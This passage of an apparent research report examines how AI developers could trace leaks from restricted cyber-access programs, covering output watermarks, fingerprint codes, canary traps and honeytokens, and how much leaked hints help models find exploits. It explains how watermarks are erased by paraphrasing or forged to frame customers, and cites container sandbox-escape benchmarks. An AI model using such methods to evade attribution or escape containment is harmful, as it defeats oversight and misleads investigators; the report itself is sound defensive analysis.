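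Repetition is one possible cause of false alarms. If a piece of code contains the same line 50 times, the same tokens follow the same context each time, so a token in that line that was favoured by chance only once adds 50 to the count. A careful tester would count that token once. Fernandez and colleagues developed tests that remain valid at false-alarm rates below 1 in a million, the range an access program with 200 customers would need.

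### Why code and short findings are hard to trace

Researchers measure the freedom a model has in choosing each token as entropy, in bits. A choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit of entropy, like a coin flip, and a forced choice has none. Much of a program is nearly forced, because the wrong bracket or function name would break it. Anthropic says this is why code generally carries less of its watermark than other writing.

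At ten tokens a line, the table's 6,700 tokens would be about 670 lines of code. If the bank's exploit were only 60 lines long, it would have about 600 tokens. With 53% of them favoured, it would score about 1.5 on the bank's own key, and around 14 innocent customers would score at least that high by chance. The developer would have a better chance of identifying the bank if the analyst also leaked the model's explanation of the exploit, because a single paragraph of ordinary prose could be long enough.

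Investigators can also combine evidence from several leaks. Four exploits of 2,000 tokens each would together contain enough text to identify the customer, though none would alone. Investigators would need a good reason to think the four came from the same source, such as one seller offering all of them.

Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *CODE ACROSTIC*, used a list of cue words to find the parts of a program where the model has more choice, and put the watermark there. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, their watermark was easier to detect than those of three earlier methods and preserved the code's usefulness better. They also found that simple edits that leave a program working greatly weaken existing code watermarks.

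A finding may be too short to watermark. A sentence saying that a program mishandles file names longer than 255 characters has perhaps 20 tokens. Even if all of them were favoured, z would be only about 4.5, below the threshold for 200 customers. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) improved the tracing of short texts by converting each identifier into a longer code with built-in redundancy. Its results were still weaker for very short texts from some models, because those texts had too little entropy.

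The z-test doesn't use all of the available signal, so better designs could work on shorter texts. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* that to single out one of *N* customers with a total false-accusation risk of δ, an ideal system needs about log(*N*/δ) / *h* tokens, where *h* is the average entropy per token. For 200 customers and a risk of 1 in 10,000, log(*N*/δ) is about 21 bits, so prose with one bit of entropy per token would need about 21 tokens. If the most likely choice for every token in a program had a 98% probability, each token would have at least 0.14 bits of entropy, and about 150 tokens would be enough.

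That is much better than 6,700, but it would be hard to achieve with a real leak. The ideal system compares the leaked text with the original token by token, so it doesn't tolerate edits. It also needs the probability that the model gave each token, which depends on the prompt, and a developer that doesn't keep logs may not have that. Li and colleagues also proved that, over a range of lengths, a text can be recognized as machine-made but is too short to attribute to a user. They found this gap in experiments with three small language models.

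Some watermarks are undetectable without the key. According to *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), no known scheme of this kind could also withstand meaningful edits when almost all the tokens had around one bit of entropy or less. Many of the tokens in an exploit would have far less than one bit.

### Customers who combine their outputs

A developer can write the customer's number into the text instead of testing one key per customer. Eight binary digits are enough for 200 customers. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) uses two keys for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1. A customer's text carries the marks of eight keys, and the developer tests 16 keys instead of 200. Testing fewer keys would matter for a service like ChatGPT, which reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time, but a restricted program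 could easily test every customer's key.

A plain customer number can point to an innocent customer if two others work together. Suppose customer 3 (00000011) and customer 12 (00001100) combine passages from their outputs. The developer can read the first four digits correctly because both customers have zeros there. The marks for the last four digits conflict, so the developer might read them as 1111 and accuse customer 15 (00001111).

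Cryptographers worked on similar problems long before language models. In traitor tracing, which Chor, Fiat and Naor introduced, each subscriber to a pay-television channel gets a different set of decryption keys. If someone builds a pirate decoder, the broadcaster can examine its keys to find out who supplied them. The schemes in *Tracing traitors* (Chor, Fiat and colleagues, 2000) address the equivalent of an access leak, but they don't help if the customer records a film and passes on the recording, which is closer to an artifact leak.

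Two people whose copies carry marks in the content itself can compare them, find the places where they differ, and alter those places to hide who they are. The usual assumption is that colluders can't see, and so can't change, a mark that is the same in all their copies. Boneh and Shaw's *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, from the late 1990s, describes codes that can still identify a colluder. The length of these codes grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so planning for four colluders instead of two makes a code about 16 times as long.

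*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) reduced the growth to the square of the number of colluders and proved that no code could improve on this by more than a constant factor. In a Tardos code, the distributor chooses a random probability *p* for each position, usually close to 0 or 1. Each customer then gets a 1 in that position with probability *p* and a 0 otherwise. When a leaked copy has a 1 in some position, the distributor adds √((1 − p)/p) to the score of every customer who has a 1 there and subtracts √(p/(1 − p)) from the scores of the others.

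This scoring gives the most weight to unusual matches. Having a 1 in some position adds about 10 points if only 1% of customers were expected to have one there, but only 0.1 if 99% were. An innocent customer's gains and losses cancel out on average, while the colluders' combined score keeps rising because the leaked copy was made from theirs. If the code is long enough, at least one colluder's score passes the threshold for an accusation.

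Tardos's original formula for the length of the code is 100c² ln(1/ε), where *c* is the number of colluders and ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent customer. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues showed in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a code about one-fifth as long would typically be enough. They considered false accusations the most important error, because if they were at all common, every accusation would be dubious. Missing a leaker matters less, since the distributor can collect more evidence from later leaks.

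*The Blob* (2020) gives a later approximation of the number of binary digits needed, (π²/2)*c*² ln(*U*/*P*), where *c* is the number of colluders, *U* is the number of customers and *P* is the total risk of a false accusation. For 200 customers and a risk of 1 in 10,000, the watermark needs about 290 binary digits for two colluders, 640 for three and 7,200 for ten.

Films have room for codes of this size. Škorić and colleagues put the capacity of video at about seven digits a minute, so a two-hour film could hold around 840 digits, enough for three colluders. Text has less room. If 70% of tokens are favoured, reading one digit with 98% accuracy takes about 21 tokens, so a code for two colluders would need about 6,000 tokens. In program code with 53% of tokens favoured, each digit would take about 1,100 tokens, and the whole watermark code more than 300,000.

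Cohen and colleagues combined fingerprinting codes with language-model watermarks. With very high probability, their scheme lets the developer identify at least one colluding user without accusing an innocent one, even if the colluders edit the text and prompt the model many times. This guarantee applies only if enough of the model's output survives in the leaked text, and the amount required grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders. The proof also assumes an underlying watermark that nobody without the key can detect, and it doesn't give the number of tokens a real model would need.

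A program with only 200 customers could probably handle simple collusion with one key per customer. If two customers each contribute half the passages in a text, both keys will still match more tokens than chance would. The share of tokens that each key favours falls from 70% to about 60%, so the developer needs four times as much text, or about 600 tokens. With three equal contributors, it would need about 1,350. The required length again grows with the square of the number of colluders, but it starts much lower, and the developer could identify all of them. This simple calculation doesn't cover colluders who also rewrite the text.

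Tardos codes also help trace copies of a model. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses similar codes to give each licensee's copy a distinct mark. Its method identified the licensee at least 98.8% of the time from the model's output probabilities alone, and up to 100% of the time with access to the model's inner workings. This might help a developer that distributes its weights, but customers of the restricted cyber programs never receive a copy of the model.

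### Rewriting the text

Watermarks work best when someone copies a text without changing it much. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely but replacing every word will. On its help page, it warns that paraphrasing, translating or mixing the text into other writing can also make the mark undetectable.

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the output much worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed output is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead to a wide range of other good outputs. The attacker doesn't need to have the secret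 key or know which watermark the developer used.

The proof relies on marked texts being rare among all good texts. They have to be rare, because otherwise the test would flag many texts that have nothing to do with the model. Someone who moves at random among good texts will therefore probably end up at an unmarked one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three watermarks in text by Llama 2 7B, a small open model. The average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, 8.2 to 1.5 and 3.5 to 0.7. They then asked GPT-4 to compare the texts before and after, on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the altered version). The average ratings were between −0.07 and −0.09, so the text had hardly got worse.

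The first assumption is easy to satisfy for an exploit, because an attacker can run it to see whether it still works. The second is less certain, because small changes to a program may lead to few other working versions. But such a program also has little room for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a request has only one good answer, that answer can't carry a watermark.

The theorem is less decisive for leaked reports than for essays. Under the theorem, the attacker can replace one good essay with a different one, while someone selling a vulnerability report has to keep the technical details correct. But the seller can rewrite nearly everything else, because the buyer cares about the details and not the wording. A person who retells a finding from memory doesn't copy any of the model's word choices.

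Watermarks that a skilled attacker can remove may still catch careless people. An employee who forwards a report in a hurry might not think about its wording, and one who tries to remove the mark has to do extra work without knowing whether it is gone. Cohen and colleagues argue that even a little extra work can make misuse significantly harder. The developer would benefit most if it kept its detector private, since a leaker who could test his text would know when it was safe to send. Anthropic currently limits its detector to groups such as regulators, law enforcement, researchers and some enterprises that need it for legal compliance.

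### Framing an innocent customer

A forged watermark could do more harm than a missing one, because an innocent company could lose its access. In *Pin It on Anyone* (October 2026), Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda presented what they believe is the first attack that can change the account number in a watermarked text to a chosen victim's. They tested it on five watermarking methods and four language models. It succeeded in almost all cases when the attacker had enough accounts, although some methods were harder to attack.

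The attack requires detailed information about the unmarked model's probabilities, which anyone can get if the model's weights are public. For a closed model like Mythos, Batorski and colleagues describe the attack as an insider threat. The attack also depends on every customer's mark being made with the same secret key. Giving every customer an independent key should make this attack harder, because an attacker's own accounts would reveal nothing about the victim's key. Other researchers have shown that attackers can learn to imitate a watermark by studying enough marked text, so a customer that publishes a lot of the model's writing might still be vulnerable.

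Making a watermark harder to erase doesn't solve this problem. If a mark survives heavy editing, a forger can change the meaning of a victim's genuine text without removing the mark.

A watermark match is a good reason to investigate a customer but not enough to suspend one. If the developer still has the logs, it can check whether the customer ever received the text. A customer that holds the logs has a strong reason to share them if they would clear its name. Even a genuine match wouldn't show which person leaked the text.

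### Models trained on the outputs

Some people leak outputs in bulk, such as the resellers who sold Claude transcripts to AI companies. If a company trains a model on watermarked text, the new model may also learn to prefer the watermark's favoured tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity, because the training text leaves a detectable trace in the model. Batorski and colleagues cite other research in which a model trained on another model's outputs picked up that model's watermark.

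With a suspect model, unlike a leaked exploit, investigators can ask for as much text as they need, so they can detect a very faint preference. If only 51% of the model's tokens were favoured, they would need about 60,000 tokens to reach the threshold for 200 customers. That is about the length of a short novel, which a model can write cheaply. Investigators would have to ask varied questions to avoid counting the same phrases repeatedly.

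Tracing the individual sellers would be much harder. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February used about 24,000 accounts. If each account had its own key, each key would have marked only a tiny part of the training data, and the new model might not learn any key's pattern well enough for the developer to detect it. A single key for all customers would leave a stronger trace, but it would show only that someone had trained the model on Claude's outputs. A developer could use both kinds of key, though both would draw on the same limited number of free word choices.

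*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) suggests that when several parties train a model together, a watermark that survives training may be less robust in other ways.

A mark that survives training could also mislead investigators. Suppose an employee sells a large collection of the bank's outputs, and a company trains a new model on them. If that model learns the bank's pattern, text it writes for strangers might match the bank's key. Investigators might then trace an exploit to the bank, which was the source of the training data but never saw the exploit.

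## Canary traps, honeytokens and barium-meal tests

A canary trap gives each recipient a slightly different version of the same information. A barium-meal test gives a distinctive item to one suspect, and a honeytoken is a fake item that honest people have no reason to use. If a developer plants a difference, a single leaked sentence may be enough to identify the source, whereas a watermark needs a long text because each word carries only a faint trace of the key.

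### Canary traps

Tom Clancy coined the term "canary trap" in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, although intelligence agencies already used the method. The novel's hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a secret report and gives each of 96 numbered copies a different combination. He makes the paragraphs lurid so that reporters will want to quote them word for word. Quotations from two paragraphs would narrow the source to about three copies on average, and a quotation from a third could identify the exact copy.

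The most famous real example is poorly documented. In October 2022, NDTV reported a tweet by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, about a leak in 2008. He wrote that Tesla had sent every employee an email with a different pattern of one or two spaces between sentences, and that the pattern identified the leaker. But The Intercept (2022) found accounts of the same investigation that described other methods. A 2015 biography of Musk said he searched printer logs for a document close in size to the leaked letter, and two news outlets reported that the investigation relied on fingerprints from a printout. The spacing story may be true, but it is weak evidence that the method works.

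Another trap at Tesla reportedly failed in 2009. Employees received slightly different versions of an email, with "I am" in some and "I'm" in others, for example. Tesla's general counsel then apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Employees could compare it with theirs to find the differences, or leak his version so that the leak would be traced to him.

Much better evidence comes from the Canadian province of Alberta. Elections Alberta, which runs the province's elections, gives copies of the voter list to political parties. Each copy has features that identify its recipient, according to the agency's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026). The agency's lawyer told a court that every copy contains fake names, Calgary Journal reported. In April 2026, investigators checked an online voter database published by the Centurion Project, a group that wants Alberta to leave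 Canada. The fake names in the database matched those in the copy that the agency had given to the Republican Party of Alberta in 2025.

The agency received credible information about the database on April 27 and obtained an injunction against the group on April 30. The trap therefore helped it act quickly, but the fake names could not undo any copying of the database, which contained details of nearly three million people. An anonymous tip, rather than the fake names, alerted investigators.

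The agency had learned of possible misuse a few weeks earlier. Elections Alberta explains in its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) that it may not open an investigation without "reasonable grounds to believe an offence has occurred". Farrell's *Alberta’s elections agency calls for stricter voter list changes, more authority* (2026) reported that the justice minister's office denied that this law had caused the delay. An AI developer can investigate on weaker suspicions, but it also needs to obtain the leaked text before it can look for differences.

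### How many differences a trap needs

To give each of 200 partners a different version of a security briefing, a developer could vary the wording in eight places, with two options in each. This allows 2⁸ = 256 versions, whereas seven places would allow only 128.

A leaker may quote only part of the briefing. If the leaked passage contains four of the eight places where the copies differ, investigators can sort the 200 partners into 16 groups but can't tell the partners within a group apart.

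| Places in the leaked passage | Versions they distinguish | Partners who could be the source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | about 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 or 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 |

Eight places are also too few to prevent false matches. Because 200 of the 256 combinations are assigned to partners, a text with randomly chosen wordings would match some partner 78% of the time. If the leaker changed one of the eight wordings, the result would probably match an innocent partner.

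More differences reduce this risk. If the wording varies in 21 places and each partner gets a randomly chosen version, a random set of wordings would match one of the 200 partners' versions about once in 10,000 tries. If the leaker changed one wording, the chance that some innocent partner's version would match the leak as closely as the leaker's own would be about 1 in 500. These figures assume that all 21 places appear in the leak, so a careful developer would spread many more through a long briefing. Partners who compared their copies could still find and alter the differences, as they could with a watermark.

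The kind of difference between copies matters as much as the number. The Intercept points out that retyping a document removes marks made with spaces, fonts or lookalike characters, but not differences in wording. Paraphrasing the document removes those too, so only differences in the facts are likely to survive.

| Difference between copies | How a leaker could remove it | Cost to an honest reader |
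|---|---|---|
| Spacing or lookalike characters | Retype the text | Almost none in prose, but lookalike characters can break code |
| Wording | Paraphrase | Almost none |
| Choice or order of true details | Leave out the details or reorder them | Some readers may miss something useful |
| A false detail | Leave it out, if the leaker knows it is false | The reader may act on it |

Small marks can still catch people who copy without looking closely. The website Genius once alternated straight and curly apostrophes in its song lyrics to spell "red-handed" in Morse code. The same pattern then appeared in lyrics in Google's search results.

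### Barium-meal tests

The barium-meal test is named after a medical procedure in which a patient swallows barium so that doctors can follow it through the gut on an X-ray. Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, described the espionage version in his 1987 memoir *Spycatcher*. The British government tried and failed to suppress the memoir, according to a book review published by the CIA (2025). In a typical test, an agency tells a suspected double agent that someone has left documents in a certain hiding place. If a visitor disturbs the hiding place, the suspect probably passed on the information.

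A British libel case tested the method in court. Coleen Rooney, who is married to a footballer, noticed that stories from her private Instagram account were reaching the press. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Vardy 0* (2022), she posted invented stories that only one recipient could see, and these leaked too. In October 2019 she publicly named the account of Rebekah Vardy, another footballer's wife, as the source. Vardy sued her for libel and lost in July 2022. The judge found the accusation substantially true, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022).

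The test showed which account the stories had passed through, but the court still had to decide who was responsible. According to the law firm Wiggin, Vardy accepted that her agent, Caroline Watt, might have used the account and had some involvement, but denied authorizing or knowing about any leak. The judge found that Watt had probably passed the information to journalists and that Vardy "knew of, condoned and was actively engaged in this process", Press Gazette reported. The invented stories were only part of the evidence. Inforrm (2022) reported that the judge held Vardy to be a party to the disclosure of eight posts, and that the decision rested on a detailed study of the chronology.

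A test that finds nothing does little to clear a suspect, because the leak may run through a channel that wasn't tested, or the adversary may suspect a trap and ignore the bait. In 1985 the CIA was losing sources in the Soviet Union and suspected that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had penetrated its communications. It ran tests late that year and saw no discernible response from the KGB. But in June the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had handed over documents identifying more than ten sources.

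Barium-meal tests are also slow if the investigator doesn't have a suspect. A developer with 200 partners could send out a series of distinctive items, each to a random half of the partners. Each item that leaked would rule out about half of the remaining suspects, so finding a single source would take about eight leaks. The source would receive only half of the items, so if they passed on a quarter of those, the developer would need to send about 64. A canary trap with enough differences between copies could identify the same source from one leak.

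### Honeytokens

Canary traps and barium-meal tests depend on someone finding the leaked information, but a honeytoken can raise an alarm as soon as someone uses it. For example, a company might leave a fake API key in an old script where only a snooper would look. The key gives no access to anything, but the company's systems report any attempt to use it. If the company puts a different key in each place, the alarm also shows where the snooper found it.

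Elections Alberta now uses its fake names in a similar way. On May 1, 2026, the agency announced that it would check petitions for the names it had planted in the Republican Party's list. Because these voters don't exist, finding one on a petition would suggest that somebody had copied names from the list. The agency scrutinizes any such petition further but doesn't automatically reject it.

Honeytokens can produce far fewer false alarms than software that looks for unusual behavior. In the earlier example of 10,000 users and five leakers, only 4% of the people flagged by a fairly good detector were leakers. Suppose half the leakers try a planted key, along with one honest user in 10,000. The key would then flag an average of 2.5 leakers and one honest user, so about 70% of the people flagged would be leakers.

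Honest users of a cyber program might set off false alarms, because professional testers look for forgotten keys and try them. An AI agent working for a tester may do the same. If 1% of honest users tried a planted key, only about 2% of the alarms would point to dishonest users. Companies can reduce the problem by keeping honeytokens away from systems their testers have permission to attack.

Experiments suggest that decoys can affect attackers, but provide less evidence about disloyal employees. In 2009, Bowen and colleagues at Columbia University described a system that generates decoy documents with fake login details. Using the details triggers an alert, and a hidden beacon can report when and where someone opens the document. Ben Salem and Stolfo, also at Columbia, later ran two user studies on where to place such documents and what makes them effective against an intruder using someone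 else's account. More tempting decoys may catch more intruders, but the account's real owner may also open them by mistake.

In the Tularosa study, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had more than 130 professional penetration testers attack a network over two days. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoy systems and whether they told the testers to expect deception. Compared with attacks on a network without any deception, the testers' behavior changed most when decoys were present and the testers knew deception was possible.

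This result suggests that a company can announce that it uses decoys without making them useless. The warning may even help, because an attacker then has to doubt everything he finds. But the testers were exploring an unfamiliar network. A bank's analyst already knows which systems his colleagues use, so he would avoid the fakes more easily. He would also have no reason to try a fake key if he only wanted to leak an exploit that he had permission to request.

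### Possible uses in a restricted-access program

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said that it uses any of these techniques in its cyber program. That is weak evidence that they don't, since a company might keep its traps secret. But an organization can disclose that it uses traps without revealing the details. Elections Alberta openly states that it marks every list, which may deter some leakers, but it doesn't publish the fake names. The uses below are possibilities for AI developers, though other organizations have tried some of them.

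A developer could set a canary trap by sending its partners differently worded briefings about an unreleased model. Apple reportedly fired an employee in 2023 after sending staff emails with different combinations of software release dates. Varying the briefings would help the developer find someone who forwards them to journalists, but it wouldn't reveal who leaked an exploit that the model wrote for one customer.

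Fake model names might have helped in the Mythos Preview incident, in which the unapproved group reportedly guessed the model's online location. Suppose Anthropic had set up nine fake locations that looked as plausible as the real one. Someone guessing at random among the ten would have had a 90% chance of trying a fake before the real one. The group had details from a data breach, so its guesses may have been much better than random. Still, if a fake location had set off an alarm on the first day, Anthropic would have had a chance to stop the group's access early, rather than after at least two weeks.

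Each vendor's system could have its own fake locations and unused keys, so that an alarm would also show which vendor to contact. This would hardly affect honest contractors' work as long as the fakes never appeared in the menus they use. A contractor might still try one out of curiosity, so investigators should ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

Planting keys inside a customer's network is harder, because the developer would need the customer's permission. A customer such as a bank could plant its own keys and agree to tell the developer about any alarm. It would then have to make sure the alarm didn't go to the analyst who had tried the key.

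### What a fake vulnerability would cost

A false fact is the identifying mark most likely to survive when people pass on information in conversation. A developer could therefore put a different invented vulnerability in each partner's briefing. If one later appeared elsewhere, the developer would know which partner had received it, even if it had spread only by word of mouth.

A fake vulnerability would waste honest partners' time, because they would try to fix it. If each of 200 partners spent two working days establishing that its fake vulnerability didn't exist, they would lose 400 days, or nearly two years of one person's work. Some would also report the flaw to the program's maintainers, who may be volunteers with real vulnerabilities still to fix. In June, Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, so fake reports would add to the work defenders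 have the least time for. An engineer trying to remove the fake flaw might also introduce a real one.

The loss of trust could last longer. Partners who learned that a developer sometimes invents vulnerabilities would have a reason to wait for confirmation of every warning, and each delay would help attackers. Alberta's fake voters are much less harmful, because one extra name among millions might waste only a stamp or a phone call.

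A developer could tell one trusted person at each partner which entry is fake. That person could stop her colleagues from wasting time on it, but the trap would no longer work against her, and her colleagues might wonder why she told them to ignore a finding.

Using a real vulnerability as bait would be worse. A barium-meal test succeeds only if the information gets out. Rooney testified about one of her invented stories, "I wanted the story to run so I had evidence," according to paNOW. A developer that told only its suspect about a real flaw would have to leave other defenders uninformed while it waited for a leak.

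A safer way to vary a vulnerability report is to give each partner a different true version, since several may be equally useful. Suppose a file-transfer program crashes whenever a file name is longer than 255 characters. One partner's report could demonstrate the crash with a name of 300 characters, the next partner's with 301, and so on. Using 200 different lengths would give every partner a unique number. If a careless seller passed on the demonstration unchanged, the length of the file name would identify which partner's report it came from.

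A leaker who knew about the trick could give a different length, which might belong to an innocent partner. The developer could make this less likely by using widely scattered lengths or by also varying other details, such as the characters in the file name. Neither measure would help with the dinner conversation, where the analyst would probably mention only "very long file names". For a leak like that, the developer would have to choose between planting a false fact that wastes defenders' time and having no mark.

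### Accusing the wrong recipient

A canary trap identifies which copy leaked, but many people may have seen that copy. After Elections Alberta traced the voter list to the Republican Party's copy, its lawyer still couldn't say how the Centurion Project had obtained it. "I don't know if the list was left out on a desk," he told the court. The party's leader said the party had told the group not to use any information that came from the party. On December 1, seven months after the injunction, Farrell reported that several investigations were still under way, including one by the national police.

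The same thing could easily happen at an approved bank. If its security chief forwards her copy of a briefing to 40 colleagues, a leaked quotation with her wording could have come from any of 41 people. She may be the least likely leaker if she has the most to lose. The bank could narrow the list by giving each person a different version, and varying the text in six places, with two possible wordings at each, would be enough for 41 people. But it would have to prepare those versions before the leak, or wait for the person to leak again.

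A leaker who sees two versions of a briefing could also frame a colleague by copying the colleague's wording, just as Tesla's employees could have leaked the general counsel's email. When a leak exactly matches one person's copy, investigators should therefore ask who else had seen that copy.

Investigators should question a suspected leaker privately. The court in the Rooney case found the accusation against Vardy substantially true, but noted that members of the public had subjected her to "vile abuse" after Rooney made it on Twitter. An innocent security chief could suffer similar treatment, and might lose her job, before anyone discovered that a colleague had leaked her copy.

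Alberta's court ordered the party and the separatist group to name, within four days, everyone to whom they had given the voter list or access to its contents. An AI developer could ask a partner for a similar list of everyone who had been briefed. The list would be useful only if the partner had kept track and the person compiling it wasn't the leaker.

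## Leaked knowledge and leaked artifacts

When an analyst repeats one line of a report to a friend from memory, the harm depends on what the friend can do with that line. Researchers have tested something similar by giving AI models different amounts of information about known flaws.

### One flaw, four leaks

Suppose an analyst at an approved bank uses a Mythos model to examine a compression library, shared code that thousands of other programs include. The model finds that a function called read_header does not check the length stated in the file it is unpacking. A file with a false length can make the library overwrite nearby memory and give the sender control of the machine. The model writes a detailed report and a working exploit.

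An outsider who gets the exploit can attack machines running the affected version without understanding the flaw. One who gets only the report knows what triggers the flaw and why, but still has to write an exploit. One who gets only the function's name has to find the flaw in that function, and one who hears only that the library has a serious flaw has to search the whole library.

Anthropic appears to consider it fairly safe to reveal only that a flaw exists. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) announced that the model had found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, although two of the three they planned to write up were still unpatched.

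| What leaks | What a recipient can do | Mark it can carry | How long it stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | Attack unpatched machines immediately | Planted details, a weak watermark | Until owners install the fix |
| Full report | Write an exploit, or have a model write one | Watermark, differences in wording or detail | Until owners install the fix |
| Name of the function | Search one function instead of a library | None | Mostly until the fix is public, since the fix shows where the flaw was |
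| Fact that a flaw exists | Decide that the library is worth searching | None, unless the developer invented the flaw | Mostly until the fix is public |

A developer can't mark the function's name because there is only one correct name to give. It can't revoke the name either. Closing the analyst's account stops him from asking new questions, but he still remembers the name.

The outsider can also use a public model to turn the name into a new exploit. That exploit would probably share no distinctive text with the one in the developer's logs, so a search of those logs would find nothing. Any watermark in the new exploit would come from the public model.

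### How much a hint is worth

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, the operating system with the 27-year-old flaw, took about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight," some of which a leak gives the recipient.

Anthropic assigned each run a different file, so someone who knew which file contained the flaw could skip the rest. If one in ten runs on that file succeeded, finding it would take ten runs on average and cost about $500, one-fortieth of the original budget. The original search also produced several dozen other findings, so the true saving would be smaller.

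*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, a maker of code-scanning tools, measures more directly how much it helps to know a function's name. Semgrep gave public models either a whole file or only the faulty function, and ran each test eight times per model. One of the two flaws tested was a 17-year-old mistake in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let anyone on the internet take over a server running its file-sharing software. For this flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the function and part of the mechanism in 2 of 16 runs when given the whole file, and in all 16 when given only the function.

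The OpenBSD flaw was harder to find because it depends on three mistakes in the code. When given the function, the same two models found at least one mistake in every run but all three only once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw all eight times. Knowing a function's name therefore helps most when the flaw is simple enough to see by looking at that function.

Knowing which file contains a flaw can help much less. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos, and each model had three attempts per flaw. Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the assigned flaw, and five of those six were by GPT-5.5. The models often settled early on other suspicious code in the same file. David and Gervais list one model as Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4, so their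 results probably understate what a good public model could do at the time.

The best-known test of this kind came from AISLE, a company that sells a system for finding vulnerabilities and so has an interest in showing that Mythos is not essential. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight small, cheap models the vulnerable function and some context. All of them found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. On the OpenBSD flaw, one model reconstructed the whole attack, while another described the code as "robust to such scenarios." Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

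Semgrep objected that this amounted to picking out the vulnerable code before asking the model to find it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also criticizes how much help the models received. A follow-up test supports the critics. When Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, only one consistently recognized that it was safe, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that calls nearly all code vulnerable will be right about the vulnerable version even if it can't tell the two versions apart. Fort describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

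The objection is a good reason to doubt that small models could replace Mythos. But Fort's experiment is still a fairly realistic test of a knowledge leak, because a leaker who names the function has already done the searching.

AISLE responded with a simple scanner that isn't told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using small models. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two openly downloadable models, and both at first seemed to miss the flaw.

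AISLE also ran a larger test, *HoF-Bench*, in which Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 vulnerabilities that the company's system had found and told ten cheap models which files to examine (one to seven per vulnerability). The best model found 65 of the vulnerabilities in four passes. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 for $66, or less than a dollar per vulnerability. These models did far better than David and Gervais's, partly because many of the flaws were in web applications. At best, they found all 24 flaws in JavaScript but only 28 of the 45 in C, the language of most operating systems.

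Even a hint about the type of flaw can help a model exploit it, though some models benefit more than others. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested models that were told which known flaw, or which type of flaw, would let them break out of a sealed test environment. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled with the hint. GPT-5 worked faster with the hint at first, but with a larger budget it did about as well without it.

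### How long the secret lasts

Fixing the library removes most of the secret's value, but attackers can compare the old and new versions to see where to look for the flaw.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents do this with compiled programs, which lack readable source code. The best agent, running GPT-5.6, worked out how to trigger the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and wrote a working exploit in 20. On a subset of 20 tasks, it exploited two without the patched version and five with it. The difference is only three tasks, so the real benefit of having the patched version could be much larger or smaller. The researchers had trusted access with safeguards disabled, so an outsider using an ordinary account might do worse.

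Attackers often exploit flaws before a patch is released. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tracks the average time from patch to first known attack for exploited flaws. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out. The average doesn't show how fast attackers work from a patch, because it includes flaws they had already found themselves. The security company Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

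Two cases from 2026 give a better idea of how long an exploit takes to write. In one, Mythos Preview turned an automated report of an old Linux flaw into a full exploit in half a day, for under $1,000. In the other, a person wrote the exploit. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) describes how Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two Linux flaws on April 29 and 30 and submitted patches to a developers' mailing list. Someone else published an exploit for one of the flaws on May 7, about a week later.

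Slow patching gives a leaker more time to use what they know. In April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so a leaked function name could stay valuable for months. An exploit can keep working even after a patch is released, because many system owners are slow to install it. Wijayadi and colleagues cite a study of Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, which found that 3% of the secure sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable almost two months after its disclosure.

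### When someone else finds the same flaw

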